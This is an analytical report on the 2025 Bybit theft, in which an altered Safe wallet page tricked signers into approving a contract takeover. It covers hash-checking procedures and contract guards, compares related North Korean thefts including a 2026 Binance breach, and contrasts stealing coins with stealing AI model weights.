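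Ethereum keeps a contract's first variable in slot 0. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025), in *The Bybit Incident*, an analysis for the security company Check Point, explain that a delegatecall uses slot 0 of the contract that made the call. The function therefore replaced the address of Safe's code in Bybit's wallet with the address of the attackers' other contract, 0xbDd0…9516. Barda and colleagues, writing two days after the theft, name that contract as the target of the delegatecall, but the recipient field shows that the target was 0x9622…7242, which served only to overwrite the slot.

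Anyone can confirm the change, whereas much of the account of the break-in at Safe relies on what investigators have reported. Cyfrin gives a command that reads slot 0 as it stood at a chosen block, the unit in which Ethereum records transactions. At block 21,895,237 the slot held the address of Safe's code, and two blocks later it held the address of the attackers' code.

The new code contained two functions, one to send out all the wallet's ether and one to do the same with a token. Neither required signatures from Bybit. CertiK lists the five transactions in which the attackers called these functions, one for each kind of asset in the wallet. About an hour later, Zhou wrote in a post on X, quoted by CoinGeek, that the signed message had changed the logic of the wallet's contract.

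By replacing the wallet's controlling code, the attackers could take every asset through a transaction whose visible amount was zero. Transferring the whole ether balance to their own address would have been simpler, but it would have left the tokens behind, and any signer who read the value field would have seen an enormous sum.

The signatures were genuine, and the wallet's contract worked as designed. The hardware wallets signed the data they received after their owners approved it, and the contract carried out an instruction that three authorised people had signed. Barda and colleagues agree that the attackers exploited no flaw in the contract, but they describe Safe's reliance on signatures collected outside the blockchain, instead of votes recorded on it, as a critical vulnerability. Recorded votes would not have corrected what the signers saw, because people using the same altered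 page would have voted for the substituted transaction. But if the blockchain had recorded the full proposal with the first vote, someone watching it could have raised the alarm before the third.

A stronger criticism of the design is that the contract could do far more than Bybit needed. Rivas and colleagues argue that an exchange that only moves ether and tokens could use a simpler contract, without delegatecalls to arbitrary addresses. With EIP-712, each signer could then have seen a readable recipient and amount, because no instruction would have been hidden inside another. The attackers could still have altered such a transfer, but only by changing something a signer could read. New code can contain mistakes that years of use would already have exposed in a popular product. Bybit would also have had to pay to develop and audit the contract, but that expense looks small for a wallet holding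 more than a billion dollars.

### The clean-up and the surviving copies

The attackers uploaded clean versions of the script to Safe's storage two minutes after the malicious transaction went through, according to Sygnia's findings in The Block. That puts the clean-up at about 14:15:35. CertiK times the draining of the wallet at 14:16:11. If these times are right, the attackers restored the page shortly before they took the ether, because they already controlled the wallet and no longer needed the altered page.

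From then on, anyone who inspected the live page would have found Safe's normal code. This made it easier to suspect the signers' own machines, as Cyfrin and the first responders did.

The attackers could remove the malicious code from Safe's storage, but not from copies that other computers had already saved. Browsers save scripts to avoid downloading them again on every visit, and Sygnia recovered the altered script from Chrome's saved files on the signers' machines. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) also reports this evidence. According to Elastic, the Wayback Machine's copy from 19 February also contains the malicious code, but its copy from 21 February, made after the theft, does not.

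The cached files show that the script reached the people who signed. On their own, they would leave some doubt, because they came from Bybit's computers and Bybit was paying the investigators. The archived copy removes most of that doubt, because an independent organisation took it from Safe's public site two days before the theft. It also allowed outsiders such as Rivas and colleagues to analyse the script by 10 March, when they still regarded the details of the break-in at Safe as unknown.

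## Checks that would have exposed the altered transaction

The altered page controlled what Bybit's signers read on their computers, but each hardware wallet used the data it received. A signer who had computed the intended transfer's hash on another machine would have seen a different hash on the hardware wallet.

### A procedure for signers

Every Safe transaction has three hashes. Security Alliance, which publishes security guides for blockchain teams, explains that the domain hash identifies the wallet and its network, the message hash covers the fields of the transaction, and the Safe transaction hash combines the two. It says the message hash appears on the hardware wallet, whereas QuillAudits, an auditing firm, says the device shows the combined hash. The answer probably depends on the model, so a team should find out with a small test transfer. The signers can then follow four steps:

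1. Get the recipient, currency and amount from the person who ordered the transfer, by phone or from the company's own records. Take the recipient's full address from a list that the team keeps itself.
2. Enter the transaction's fields on a computer that never loads the signing page, and compute the hashes there.
3. Start the signature on the usual computer, and compare every character of the hash on the hardware wallet with the computed one.
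4. If anything differs, reject the request on the device and alert all the other signers at once.

The alert matters because Bybit needed any three of six signers. One who quietly declined would have left five others who could still sign.

The comparison has to cover the whole string. People tend to check only the ends, and an attacker can make those match by varying a field that has no effect, such as the unused amount in the February instruction. Matching four characters at each end takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which an ordinary graphics card can do.

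*Safe Multisig Transaction Hashes*, a free script by the pseudonymous developer pcaversaccio, computes the hashes. The developer tells signers to run it on a dedicated computer with a security-focused operating system and shut it down after each signing. Optimism's *op-txverify* (2025) does a similar job and can read the transaction from a QR code, so the checking device needs no cable or Bluetooth link.

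By default, pcaversaccio's script downloads the transaction from Safe's own service, so it does not replace the first step. It is still useful if signers read the fields it prints as well as the hashes. If the service supplies the intended fields, the hashes will not match those on the signing device. If it supplies the substituted fields, the script prints them with a warning about an untrusted delegatecall. Safe's server probably held the intended fields in February, so the second and third signers would have seen a mismatch.

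The signer who proposes a transaction cannot use the default mode, because the transaction is not yet on Safe's service to download. That signer has to enter the fields in an interactive mode, which fills any blank with a value from Safe's service or with zero. *Safe Tx Hash Verifier for Mitigating UI Spoofing Risk*, a proposal on the forum of the staking service Lido, likewise requires the hash to be computed from the true, intended values.

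The transfer order will not include two of those values, the sequence number and the gas limit. The signer can read the sequence number independently from the blockchain. The gas limit is an estimate, and an honest transaction will fail the comparison if the signer enters a different figure from the page's. The team can agree on a fixed limit, or accept the page's number if the gas price is zero. A nonzero gas price needs more care, since gas refunds can hide a payment to someone else, as pcaversaccio warns.

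### The Bybit transaction as a worked example

The amount Bybit meant to move on 21 February is uncertain, so this example uses the real transfer of 3 February as the order. A Safe transaction has ten fields, and the altered page changed five of them.

| Field | Entered from the order | Received by the hardware wallet | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0xf89d…aA40 (Bybit) | 0x9622…7242 (attackers) | No |
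| Value | 30,000 ether | 0 | No |
| Data | Empty | "transfer" to 0xbDd0…9516, amount 0 | No |
| Operation type | 0 | 1 | No |
| Gas limit | 45,745 | 45,746 | No |
| Base gas and gas price | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Gas token and refund receiver | Zero address | Zero address | Yes |
| Sequence number | Next in order | The same | Yes |

The script writes a fixed label and the ten fields as eleven 32-byte blocks, replacing the data field with its own hash, then hashes the blocks together to get the message hash. Changing any field gives an unrelated hash, so the one-unit difference in the gas limit would have been enough to change the result.

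The altered transaction would have had the same domain hash as the intended one, because the wallet and network were the same. A signer who compared only that hash would have approved the theft. The documentation for pcaversaccio's script includes a real example, with two runs on one wallet that differ in value, operation type and some of the gas fields. The domain hash stays at 0x1CF7…7291, while the message hash changes from 0xD910…C7A5 to 0xC7E8…1BB3.

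Safe publishes a checklist, last updated in April 2026, for devices that can display a transaction's fields separately. Its general rule is "If you can't verify it, don't sign it." Safe tells signers to confirm that they recognise the recipient, that the value is correct for an ether transfer, and that the operation type is 0. The February transaction fails all three checks.

Trail of Bits estimates that a rigorous check on multiple devices takes several minutes per transaction and considers it unrealistic for ordinary users. That objection is fair for someone who makes small payments every day, but much weaker for Bybit, which topped up its online wallet every two or three weeks from a reserve of more than a billion dollars.

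A matching hash shows only that the device received the fields the signer entered. If an attacker has deceived the person who ordered the transfer, every hash will match. Signers also have to understand the fields. This is easy for a plain ether transfer, whose data field is empty, but hard for a token transfer like the one Bybit made by delegatecall in January.

### Why three signatures protected no better than one

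Bybit's rule depended on three people's mistakes being independent. The altered page caused a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards because they all depend on the same thing.

Suppose that a bad request needs the consent of *k* approvers, and that each of them misses the problem with probability *q*, independently of the others. Suppose also that with probability *c* a single fault deceives them all. The chance that the request gets through is then

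*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ.

The numbers below are illustrative, with *q* = 0.1.

| Approvers | No shared fault (*c* = 0) | Shared fault in 5% of cases (*c* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Going from one approver to three makes approval of an altered transaction a hundred times less likely, provided the approvers don't share a fault. If they do, the chance stays at 5% or higher however many people the company adds.

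By 21 February the shared fault had already occurred, so signers who relied on the page were almost certain to approve the transaction, whether the wallet required one signature or three. The 5% estimate also understates the defender's risk because it treats the fault as an accident. An attacker who knows that several people must approve will look for a way to deceive them all, as this group did.

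An independent check reduces the chance of approving a bad request much more than extra signers do. Suppose one of the three approvers computes the hash on a separate machine and still misses a bad request one time in ten. The chance of approval falls to 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. But if all three make that check with the same script from the same website, they create another shared fault. They should use different tools, or at least copies obtained separately.

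### What the other controls catch and miss

Hash comparison depends on people doing a tedious task correctly every time. Several other controls don't require that effort, or reduce the damage if someone neglects the comparison.

| Control | Effect on the February transaction | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readable signing on the device | Could show an unknown recipient and a delegatecall | Signers who do not read the screen; contracts that nobody has described |
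| Contract rule on delegatecalls and recipients | Rejects it despite three valid signatures | Bad transfers within the rule |
| Policy service | Flags it; stops it only if the wallet requires the service's consent | Attacks outside its policies |
| Delay before execution | Leaves time to notice and cancel | Everything, if nobody is watching |
| Transfer limit | None, because the value was 0 | Any takeover of the wallet's code |
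| Pinned page code | Refuses the altered script | Attackers who can also change the pin |

The most reliable check would have been a rule enforced by a smart contract, because it does not depend on what any person sees. Ackee, which has audited Safe's contracts, describes how a Safe wallet can have a "guard", a separate contract that examines each transaction and can block it. One guard, ScopeGuard, first checks whether the operation is a delegatecall and, if so, whether the owners have allowed delegatecalls to that address. The February transaction would have failed this check. ScopeGuard then checks whether the recipient is on a list, whether that recipient may receive ether, and whether the function is allowed.

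Bybit would have had to list the contract it used for its January token transfer, or that transfer would have failed too. It may also have needed a newer version of the wallet, because Safe introduced guards in version 1.3.0. Cyfrin says Bybit's wallet was already on that version. But according to Safe's checklist, the gas limit should be zero from 1.3.0 on, and Bybit's transfer of 3 February had a limit of 45,745, which suggests an older version.

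A guard also gives power to whoever controls its list, and Ackee warns that a malicious guard can block a wallet's transactions. Safe's *Guardrail* describes a simpler guard for delegatecalls. Even if all the signers approve a new address, the guard adds it only after a delay. An attacker who tricked the signers into listing a malicious contract would still have to wait, and the owners could intervene. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation presents Guardrail partly as a tool for developers who are experimenting, and says one would not put it on a $100 million treasury without further precautions.

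Rivas and colleagues, of NCC Group, suggest an internal service that checks transactions against set policies. Such a service could have flagged the destination, which Cyfrin notes was a three-day-old contract with unpublished source code. If Safe's server stored the intended transaction fields with a signature for different fields, a program could also have detected the mismatch after the first signature, before the other two signers approved anything.

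Detection alone would not have blocked the transaction, because anyone can submit it once the signatures are complete. The service needs a veto, either as a required signer or through a guard. Ackee describes a guard for the Mixin protocol that allows execution only after a delay if a particular signer's address is among the signatures.

A delay makes the transaction's real fields public before it executes, but this helps only if someone reads them through a different page. Optimism's *Safer Safes* specifies such a delay for Safe wallets and leaves its length to the owners. Bybit's top-ups were regular enough to plan a day ahead. A delay would be harder to accommodate during a rush of withdrawals, when an exchange may need its reserves within hours.

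A transfer limit would have failed here because the February transaction moved no ether, and the code it installed would have ignored any limit written into the old code. A limit is useful only if the contract also prevents its own replacement. Dividing the reserve among several wallets is a cruder limit that doesn't depend on the contract, but attackers who controlled the page could have waited and altered a transaction from each wallet.

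Pinning the script's fingerprint in the page fails if the intruders can also alter that page. Bybit could have avoided this weakness by running its own approved copy of the page. Its staff would then have had to review each new release from Safe, and someone in a hurry might have approved a bad one.

### Safe's changes and the tools available in 2026

Safe quickly added the server check that rejects a proposal whose signature does not match its fields. A record on Coveralls (2025), a site that tracks software tests, shows that Safe's developers were correcting new checks on signers' confirmations on 4 March, eleven days after the theft.

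The check would have stopped the attackers' script, because the server would have refused the first signer's proposal. A better script could send the server the substituted fields and falsify the display on every signer's page. But the server would then hold the fields that people had signed, so an independent tool that downloaded them would show the delegatecall. The check therefore helps most if signers also review the transaction somewhere other than Safe's page.

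Safe has since added outside checks. In November 2025, it announced automated transaction checks for enterprise customers with the security company Hypernative (Safe, 2025). The Safe Ecosystem Foundation has built a more ambitious system called Safenet, in which several organisations examine each proposed transaction. According to the foundation's *Safenet Beta*, the trial version applied five fixed rules, including one against unexpected delegatecalls, which covers the February transaction.

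*Safenet Beta Q2* (Ennis, 2026) reports that the trial flagged 1,398 of 492,628 results, about 0.28%, and takes the low rate as a sign that the rules were not firing indiscriminately. That reading is reasonable, but the figure doesn't show how many flagged transactions were attacks or how many attacks the rules missed. Ennis also concludes that fixed rules were not enough. The project now focuses on whether a transaction sends money or control to an address the user did not intend.

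Safenet began full operation in October 2026 on three networks, including Ethereum, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation. It can block a transaction only if the wallet's owners have enabled its guard. Otherwise it gives advice, which a compromised page could hide.

In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched ERC-7730 (also called EIP-7730), a standard meant to end blind signing, the practice of approving transactions without being able to read them. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) lists the Bybit theft among the reasons for the standard. Developers write a "descriptor", a file that explains a contract's functions in ordinary words. Anyone can submit a descriptor to a public registry, independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides whose reviews to trust.

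Ledger, which created the standard, says clear signing never changes the transaction and only adds a display that the device itself verifies. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, says clear signing protects against a false page only if the description appears on the hardware wallet's own screen. A browser wallet on a compromised computer could show the right descriptor with false data.

Under the standard, a descriptor for Safe's own messages could have let the device show that the transaction was a delegatecall to an unknown address. That would have been enough for a signer with a firm rule against such requests to reject it. Four Pillars argues that the standard could have stopped the Bybit attack if the device had displayed the intent to replace the contract's logic, but this is too hopeful. Descriptors apply to particular contracts, so somebody would have had to write an accurate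 one for the attackers' contract. The attackers had no reason to do so, and the device would more likely have had no description of that contract.

Coverage is still thin. Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 projects on 7 May 2026. Safe was one of those projects, but wallets also have to support the standard, and Trezor planned full support for late in the second quarter. One month before the launch, Marc (2026) wrote in *Safe OpenSig. See What You're Actually Signing* that Ledger users still had to enable blind signing for Safe transactions and saw only a hash. Marc's company sells a phone app that addresses this problem by simulating the transaction and showing in advance what should appear on three older Ledger models. Newer Ledger devices can show structured fields, according to Safe's checklist. For owners of the older models, comparing hashes remains the practical check.

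### Who was responsible

Soon after the investigators reported, Zhou blamed Bybit's supplier, attributing the theft to "malicious code originating from Safe{Wallet}'s infrastructure", as quoted in Blockworks' *Solana multisig provider conducting ‘comprehensive review’ after Safe exploit*. The evidence supports his account of the cause, and a customer can reasonably expect a supplier's official page to display the transaction it sends for signature.

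But Bybit chose to let one outside web page prepare and display every transfer from its largest reserve. The head of Squads, which makes multisignature wallets for another blockchain, told Blockworks that skilled hackers can "potentially compromise any frontend" and that high-value accounts need wallets designed for them. Squads competes for the holders of those accounts, but the first point is hard to dispute. Bybit could have compared hashes without any cooperation from Safe.

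Safe defended itself by saying that its contracts and source code had no known flaw. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation a week after the theft, Safe's team told users to "remain vigilant when signing transactions". The claim about the contracts is correct, and no supplier can stop a customer from approving a transaction without reading it.

It is a poor defence of the whole service, though, because customers used the page as well as the contracts. Adnan Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan, complains that blockchain companies tend to spend heavily on securing their contracts, through audits and large rewards for reported bugs. He thought Safe had neglected the web software in front of them. Signers also need something readable to check if they are to be vigilant. In the same statement, Safe called verifiability an "ecosystem-wide challenge" and promised to lead work on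 it, thereby conceding that signers lacked good tools.

Rivas and colleagues emphasize the design of Bybit's process more than the signers' care. They argue that the wallet was far more general than the job required, and that companies should plan for blind signing because it is highly likely. Check Point Research similarly argues that requiring several signatures guarantees nothing if an attacker can deceive the signers. It recommends validating each transaction through several independent channels.

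This is the most useful of the three positions because it leads to controls that still work when people are tired or in a hurry. A guard would also have let Bybit keep Safe's well-tested contract and restrict what it could do, instead of relying on the untested code of a purpose-built contract. Ackee therefore holds that Safe's customers are responsible for configuring the protections available to them.

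Yet Ackee also says that customers often leave guards unused or misunderstand them, which was as predictable as blind signing. Bybit should have restricted a wallet that held more than a billion dollars, and it had the money and staff to do so. Safe knew that its contract would run any code three signers approved, and it could have disabled delegatecalls by default and let customers who needed them turn them on.

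## The same method in earlier and later thefts

Bybit and Safe had a warning four months before the Bybit theft. In October 2024, attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service that runs on smart contracts. They had put malware on several developers' devices. Safe's page showed those developers legitimate transactions while their hardware wallets signed malicious ones.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, by a firm that traces cryptocurrency, put North Korea's takings since 2017 at more than $6 billion. The Binance theft in October 2026 then added about the same amount in one evening. The table compares Bybit with seven other cases. A dash means that the accounts discussed below do not settle the point.

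| Case | Date and loss | Way in | What the approvers were deceived about | Attribution to North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMM Bitcoin | May 2024, $308 million | False recruiter sent a coding test to an employee of its wallet supplier | Probably the content of a genuine transfer request | Strong: US and Japanese agencies |
| WazirX | July 2024, $235 million | Disputed | The content of a transaction | Strong: joint government statement |
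| Radiant Capital | October 2024, about $50 million | Malware on developers' devices | The content of a transaction | Strong: Mandiant and joint government statement |
| Bybit | February 2025, about $1.5 billion | Developer's laptop at Safe | The content of a transaction | Strong: FBI and Mandiant |
| Unnamed cryptocurrency firm | 2025, several million dollars | Trojanised file moved from a developer's personal device to a work device | Nothing; attackers took over accounts | Moderate: Google |
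| Drift Protocol | April 2026, about $285 million | — | — | Moderate: TRM Labs |
| Bitget | September 2026, about $387 million | — | — | Weak |
| Binance | October 2026, about $6.3 billion | False job interview, then an internal AI tool | Nothing; software signed without human approval | Strong: FBI and two tracing firms |

### Three thefts in 2024

DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, was robbed through a supplier, as Bybit later was. The supplier, Ginco, makes wallet software for businesses. In late March 2024, a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted a Ginco employee who had access to the company's wallet management system. According to the FBI statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto’s DMM* (2024), the hacker sent a link to a malicious script on GitHub, disguised as a pre-employment test. The Record's *FBI attributes largest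 crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* reports that the US Defense Department and Japan's National Police Agency joined the FBI in blaming North Korea.

The agencies said that the hackers later used the employee's session cookies to get into Ginco's internal messages, and in late May probably altered a genuine transfer request from a DMM employee. If the agencies are right about the altered request, the hackers used most of the same method nine months before the Bybit theft, including stealing sessions and waiting for a real transfer. The agencies did not explain what DMM's approvers saw.

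WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost $235 million in July 2024, according to CryptoRank. Its wallet required signatures from three WazirX employees and a final one from Liminal, a custody company whose web interface they used. WazirX said the interface displayed one transaction while its staff signed another that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Liminal denied that anyone had breached its systems and blamed WazirX's computers, but on either account Liminal's signature failed as an independent check.

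The Radiant theft is better documented. On 3 September 2024 the FBI advised firms with access to large amounts of cryptocurrency to let devices on their networks download and run only approved programs. Eight days later a Radiant developer received a Telegram message that seemed to come from a former contractor, with a zipped document to review. The file installed malware, and the developer sent it to colleagues for comments. By 16 October the attackers controlled the devices of at least three developers, and Radiant's wallet needed three of its eleven signers to approve a transaction.

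Radiant's developers signed what looked like a routine change. When the page reported an error, they signed again, which seemed normal because transactions often fail for harmless reasons. Their signatures gave away ownership of Radiant's lending contracts. Mandiant attributed the theft to a North Korean group other than TraderTraitor, so at least two groups seem to have known the method.

In January 2025, the United States, Japan and South Korea published a joint statement on North Korean thefts that listed both WazirX and Radiant. Bybit was therefore part of a pattern, and anyone who ran a large multisignature wallet that month could have known the danger. At Bybit, the attackers altered the transaction in a new place. They had to infect each signer's device at Radiant, but a changed file at Safe reached all of Bybit's signers at once.

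### Later cases with less evidence

In its 2026 threat report, Google Cloud describes a 2025 theft from an unnamed cryptocurrency firm and attributes it to UNC4899 (TraderTraitor) with moderate confidence. A developer downloaded a trojanised file on a personal device, then moved it to a work device. From there the attackers reached the firm's cloud systems. They reset the passwords and second factors of several valuable accounts and withdrew several million dollars from them. The withdrawals appeared to come from the accounts' owners, so the attackers did not need anyone to approve a disguised transaction.

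TRM Labs, a tracing firm, attributes the theft from Drift Protocol, a trading service, to North Korea, along with another theft the same month from a service called KelpDAO. This is useful evidence about who took the money, but it does not establish how the thieves got Drift's transfers approved. The Drift theft therefore adds to the count of thefts but does not help compare their methods.

The theft from Bitget, an exchange, is even harder to classify. Donnelly (2026) writes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that North Korea took $387 million from it "the same way" as from Binance. But he published on 30 October, the day after the Binance theft and four days before Binance explained how the attackers had got in, so he could have known at most that both exchanges' systems had signed the thieves' transactions. *Vụ tấn công Binance*, in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, gives $388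 million and reports only that the attackers got past an internal approval system. That could describe deceived staff, a stolen password or a software fault, so the Bitget theft supports no lesson about defences.

### Binance

The attackers took Binance's money from its hot wallets. Donnelly explains that no person approves individual payments from these wallets. A signing service checks each request against the exchange's rules and signs it with the wallet's key. With no approvers to deceive, the attackers needed only a way to make the service sign.

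Binance published a preliminary report on 3 November 2026. According to the summary in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the campaign began in June, when an engineer who maintained the wallet systems tried to install an AI coding tool. He downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program many developers use to install other software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

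In September they approached another developer. C5N's *Ciberataque histórico a Binance* reports that they used a genuine job site and an invented company, and interviewed him twice, once by video call with a supposed recruiter and once with a supposed chief executive. Near the end they asked him to do a programming test. He ran it on his work computer, and its security software did not detect the malware.

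On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices. On one of them they found a permission to start new containers inside Binance's systems. Nine days later they used that permission to run a script that reached the signing service. Press summaries of the report do not explain how the AI tool helped the attackers take control of the engineers' devices.

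C5N reports that the permission was on the "first engineer's" computer, while The Block says only that it was on one of the two devices. If C5N means the man targeted in June, he was again keeping a powerful credential on his machine four months after Binance learned that attackers had singled him out.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, but the public ledgers support the last step. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* sets out TRM Labs' reasoning. On Ethereum, the attackers obtained a signature that gave their own contract control of a wallet, which they might have done with a phishing message. But they also emptied wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary signed transfers. A single deceived employee could hardly have produced all those signatures, so TRM Labs concluded that the signing system had signed for the attackers.

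A stolen key would produce the same signatures as the signing service, so the ledgers alone cannot show that the keys stayed safe. Binance said at first that it had no sign of leaked keys, and the attackers' conduct on Ethereum fits that statement. They used EIP-7702, a feature introduced in May 2025 that lets an ordinary wallet run a smart contract's code once the wallet's key has signed a delegation. According to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, this let them keep moving funds after Binance had halted withdrawals. Thieves with copies of the keys would have needed EIP-7702 less, because they could have kept signing transfers themselves.

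The attackers moved most of the money between 20:05 and 20:24 UTC, and a second wave followed at about 23:05. C5N writes that they moved bitcoin and three other currencies in four minutes, but Crypto Valley Journal's timeline shows only the first currency, XRP, leaving in those four minutes, and bitcoin leaving at 20:20.

The attackers had also rehearsed, as they had before the Bybit theft. They tried a first version of their contract on two wallets that day and the final version on a third, about four hours before the theft. TRM Labs sees the same habit in the KelpDAO theft.

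The attribution is about as strong as the one for Bybit. TRM Labs and Chainalysis named TraderTraitor within a day, and the FBI did so on 31 October, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *FBI* reports that President Trump told reporters the same evening, "We don't know if it's North Korea." He offered no other suspect, and he has often spoken of his diplomacy with Kim Jong Un. Kim's sister called the FBI's claim a political provocation, but neither her remark nor Trump's addresses the evidence.

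The account of the break-in is less well supported because it comes from Binance, which has an interest in describing a long and sophisticated campaign. Binance has hired outside firms to audit its systems, but as of 3 December it had not said when they would finish, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026). For Bybit, by contrast, an independent archive held a copy of the altered script.

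### What recurs and what varies

In all five cases where the way in is reasonably clear, the attackers began by sending a developer or engineer something to open or run: a coding test in the DMM and Binance cases, a stock-market project at Safe, a document at Radiant, and a trojanised file at the firm in Google's report. Developers and engineers often receive things like these, and their machines tend to hold credentials with broad access to a company's systems.

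The attackers then took weeks to act. About two months passed between the first contact with Ginco's employee and the DMM theft, five weeks between the Telegram message and the Radiant theft, and 17 days between the infection at Safe and the Bybit theft. At Binance the interval was at least four weeks after the false interviews, or longer counting from June. The attackers evidently spent part of that time learning how their targets approved transfers. The script on Safe's page contained the address of Bybit's cold wallet, and at Binance the attackers knew which engineers to pursue.

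The attackers also preferred to obtain a signature that gave them control, rather than one that sent them funds directly. They did this at WazirX, Radiant and Bybit, and with the Ethereum delegation at Binance, so the weakness of transfer limits was not unique to Bybit.

Deception of human approvers is less constant. It was central at WazirX, Radiant and Bybit, and probably at DMM, but the attackers did not use it at Binance or at the firm in Google's report. Crypto Valley Journal likens Binance to Bybit because the approval layer failed in both and no contract had a bug. The comparison is fair on those points, but Bybit's signers approved something they had not seen, while nobody at Binance was asked to approve anything, so a better hardware wallet screen would have made no difference there.

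The attackers also used different routes, reaching DMM and Bybit through a supplier, and Radiant and Binance through the companies' own staff. A company that responded to the Bybit theft only by examining its suppliers would not have prepared for attacks through its staff.

All of these thefts succeeded, so they cannot show how often the method works. Binance says it stopped 57 other attacks in 2026 that it suspects came from North Korea, many of which used fake interviews or tampered tools. Nobody outside Binance can check that number or what the company counts as an attack. If the number is roughly right, most attempts fail, but a group that can keep trying after dozens of failures needs to succeed only once.

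### Evidence on the recommended defences

None of these accounts describes a signer who compared hashes on a separate machine, which was the main advice after Bybit, so the cases neither confirm nor refute it. Weaker versions of that check failed in two earlier thefts. Radiant's developers simulated their transactions with an outside tool and found nothing wrong, but a simulation is useful only if it receives the same data as the hardware wallet, and the malware controlled what left their computers. WazirX required a second company to sign, much like the policy service with a veto that some experts later proposed for Bybit, but that company signed too. Both failures support the narrower recommendation that the check must get its data from a source the attacker does not control.

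The advice to keep outside code off important machines looks better, mainly because the victims had not followed it or could not enforce it. A developer at Binance ran a stranger's coding test on a work computer two years after the FBI had recommended allowing only approved programs. Binance has since tightened its device controls. In the case in Google's report, the developer had separate personal and work devices but transferred the file from one to the other, so separate machines help only if the company also blocks such transfers.

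Binance's response in June was a partial success. The security team caught the tampered installer and replaced the laptop, as textbooks advise, and the attackers apparently had to start again with someone else. But replacing the laptop did not protect anything the attackers had already read. Since Binance knew that attackers were interested in its wallet engineers, it could have removed standing permissions from all the wallet engineers' machines and required a second person's approval before anyone started a new container near the signing service. These measures would have slowed repairs to a system that customers use around the clock.

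Halting withdrawals did not stop the attackers on Ethereum because the delegated wallets no longer depended on Binance's withdrawal system. For an emergency stop to work, an exchange needs to be able to cancel such delegations quickly or prevent its signing service from signing them at all. Preventing them seems better if the exchange can pay customers without them.

It is unclear whether the attackers' requests passed the signing service's rules or bypassed them. The rules may have offered little protection if they ran in the same service that the attackers had reached. Phan Đức Trung, who heads Vietnam's blockchain association, recommends capping the assets in hot wallets, requiring several parties to sign, and monitoring activity live, according to SGGP. The cap is the most dependable of his proposals, because a compromised hot-wallet service cannot reach money outside the hot wallets.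 However, a cap also requires more frequent top-ups from cold storage, and Bybit lost its reserve during a top-up.

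## How stealing model weights differs from stealing coins

Stealing coins removes them from the owner's wallet, while stealing model weights only requires copying them. Bybit's ether left its wallet in public transactions, and the company knew of the loss within about half an hour. An AI developer whose weights were copied would still have the originals, and its service would run as before. The only traces might be an access log entry and some unexplained network traffic.

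| Point of comparison | Bybit's ether | Weights of a model in service |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief needs | Valid signatures from three signers | Permission to read the files, and a way to send them out |
| What the owner notices | An empty wallet | Possibly nothing |
| Data the thief must send | Less than a kilobyte to take over the wallet | Up to terabytes |
| Offline storage | Keys can stay offline between transfers | Only spare copies can stay offline |
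| Chance of undoing the theft | Small | Close to none |

Bybit's attackers had to get signatures from its staff, but a file server sends model weights to any account with permission to read them. An AI developer can require several people to approve access, but that rule protects only the copies it covers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists taking an extra, less secure copy as one way to steal weights. An intruder who finds a copy the rule doesn't cover has no approver to deceive, so a check like the hash comparison recommended to Bybit's signers would never be run.

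Weights are also harder to keep offline. Bybit used its cold wallet every two or three weeks and could have taken an hour to check each transfer. A commercial model has to be available to customers all day, so its weights sit in the memory of running machines. RAND lists five settings in which a developer may have to protect them: training, research, internal use, the public-facing service, and machines that another organisation runs.

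Two differences favour the AI developer. First, RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes and would grow, so copying them takes time and may show up in network monitoring. Second, the developer's storage is private. Bybit's attackers could study its wallet on the public ledger and rehearse on copies of it. An intruder at an AI company has to search for the weights and may set off an alarm during the search. RAND recommends planting decoys for intruders to find.

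### What happened to the stolen ether

By 4 March 2025, eleven days after the theft, the attackers had converted 417,348 ether, or 83%, to bitcoin and spread the proceeds over 6,954 bitcoin wallets, according to figures from Zhou in ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. By 20 March they had converted 86.29%. The Wilson Center suggests they chose bitcoin because it is harder to trace. A bitcoin payment is made up of separate pieces that investigators must follow one by one, like banknotes, while an Ethereum account has a single running balance.

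The attackers then used mixers, services that pool many people's coins to hide who owns which, and sold coins directly to individuals. They also seem to have hired criminal networks in China and Southeast Asia, which make thousands of transactions to overwhelm the people tracing the coins. Zhou published three tallies in the first two months.

| Date in 2025 | Traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
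| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

The untraceable share fell in March before rising in April, so either investigators found some of the money they had lost track of or Bybit changed how it counted. ForkLog reports that by April most of the untraceable money had gone through mixers and on to private sellers. The frozen share hardly changed, even when investigators could trace almost nine-tenths of the money. Investigators can freeze coins only when the thieves move them through a company willing to block the transfer, and the Wilson Center says those opportunities are very short.

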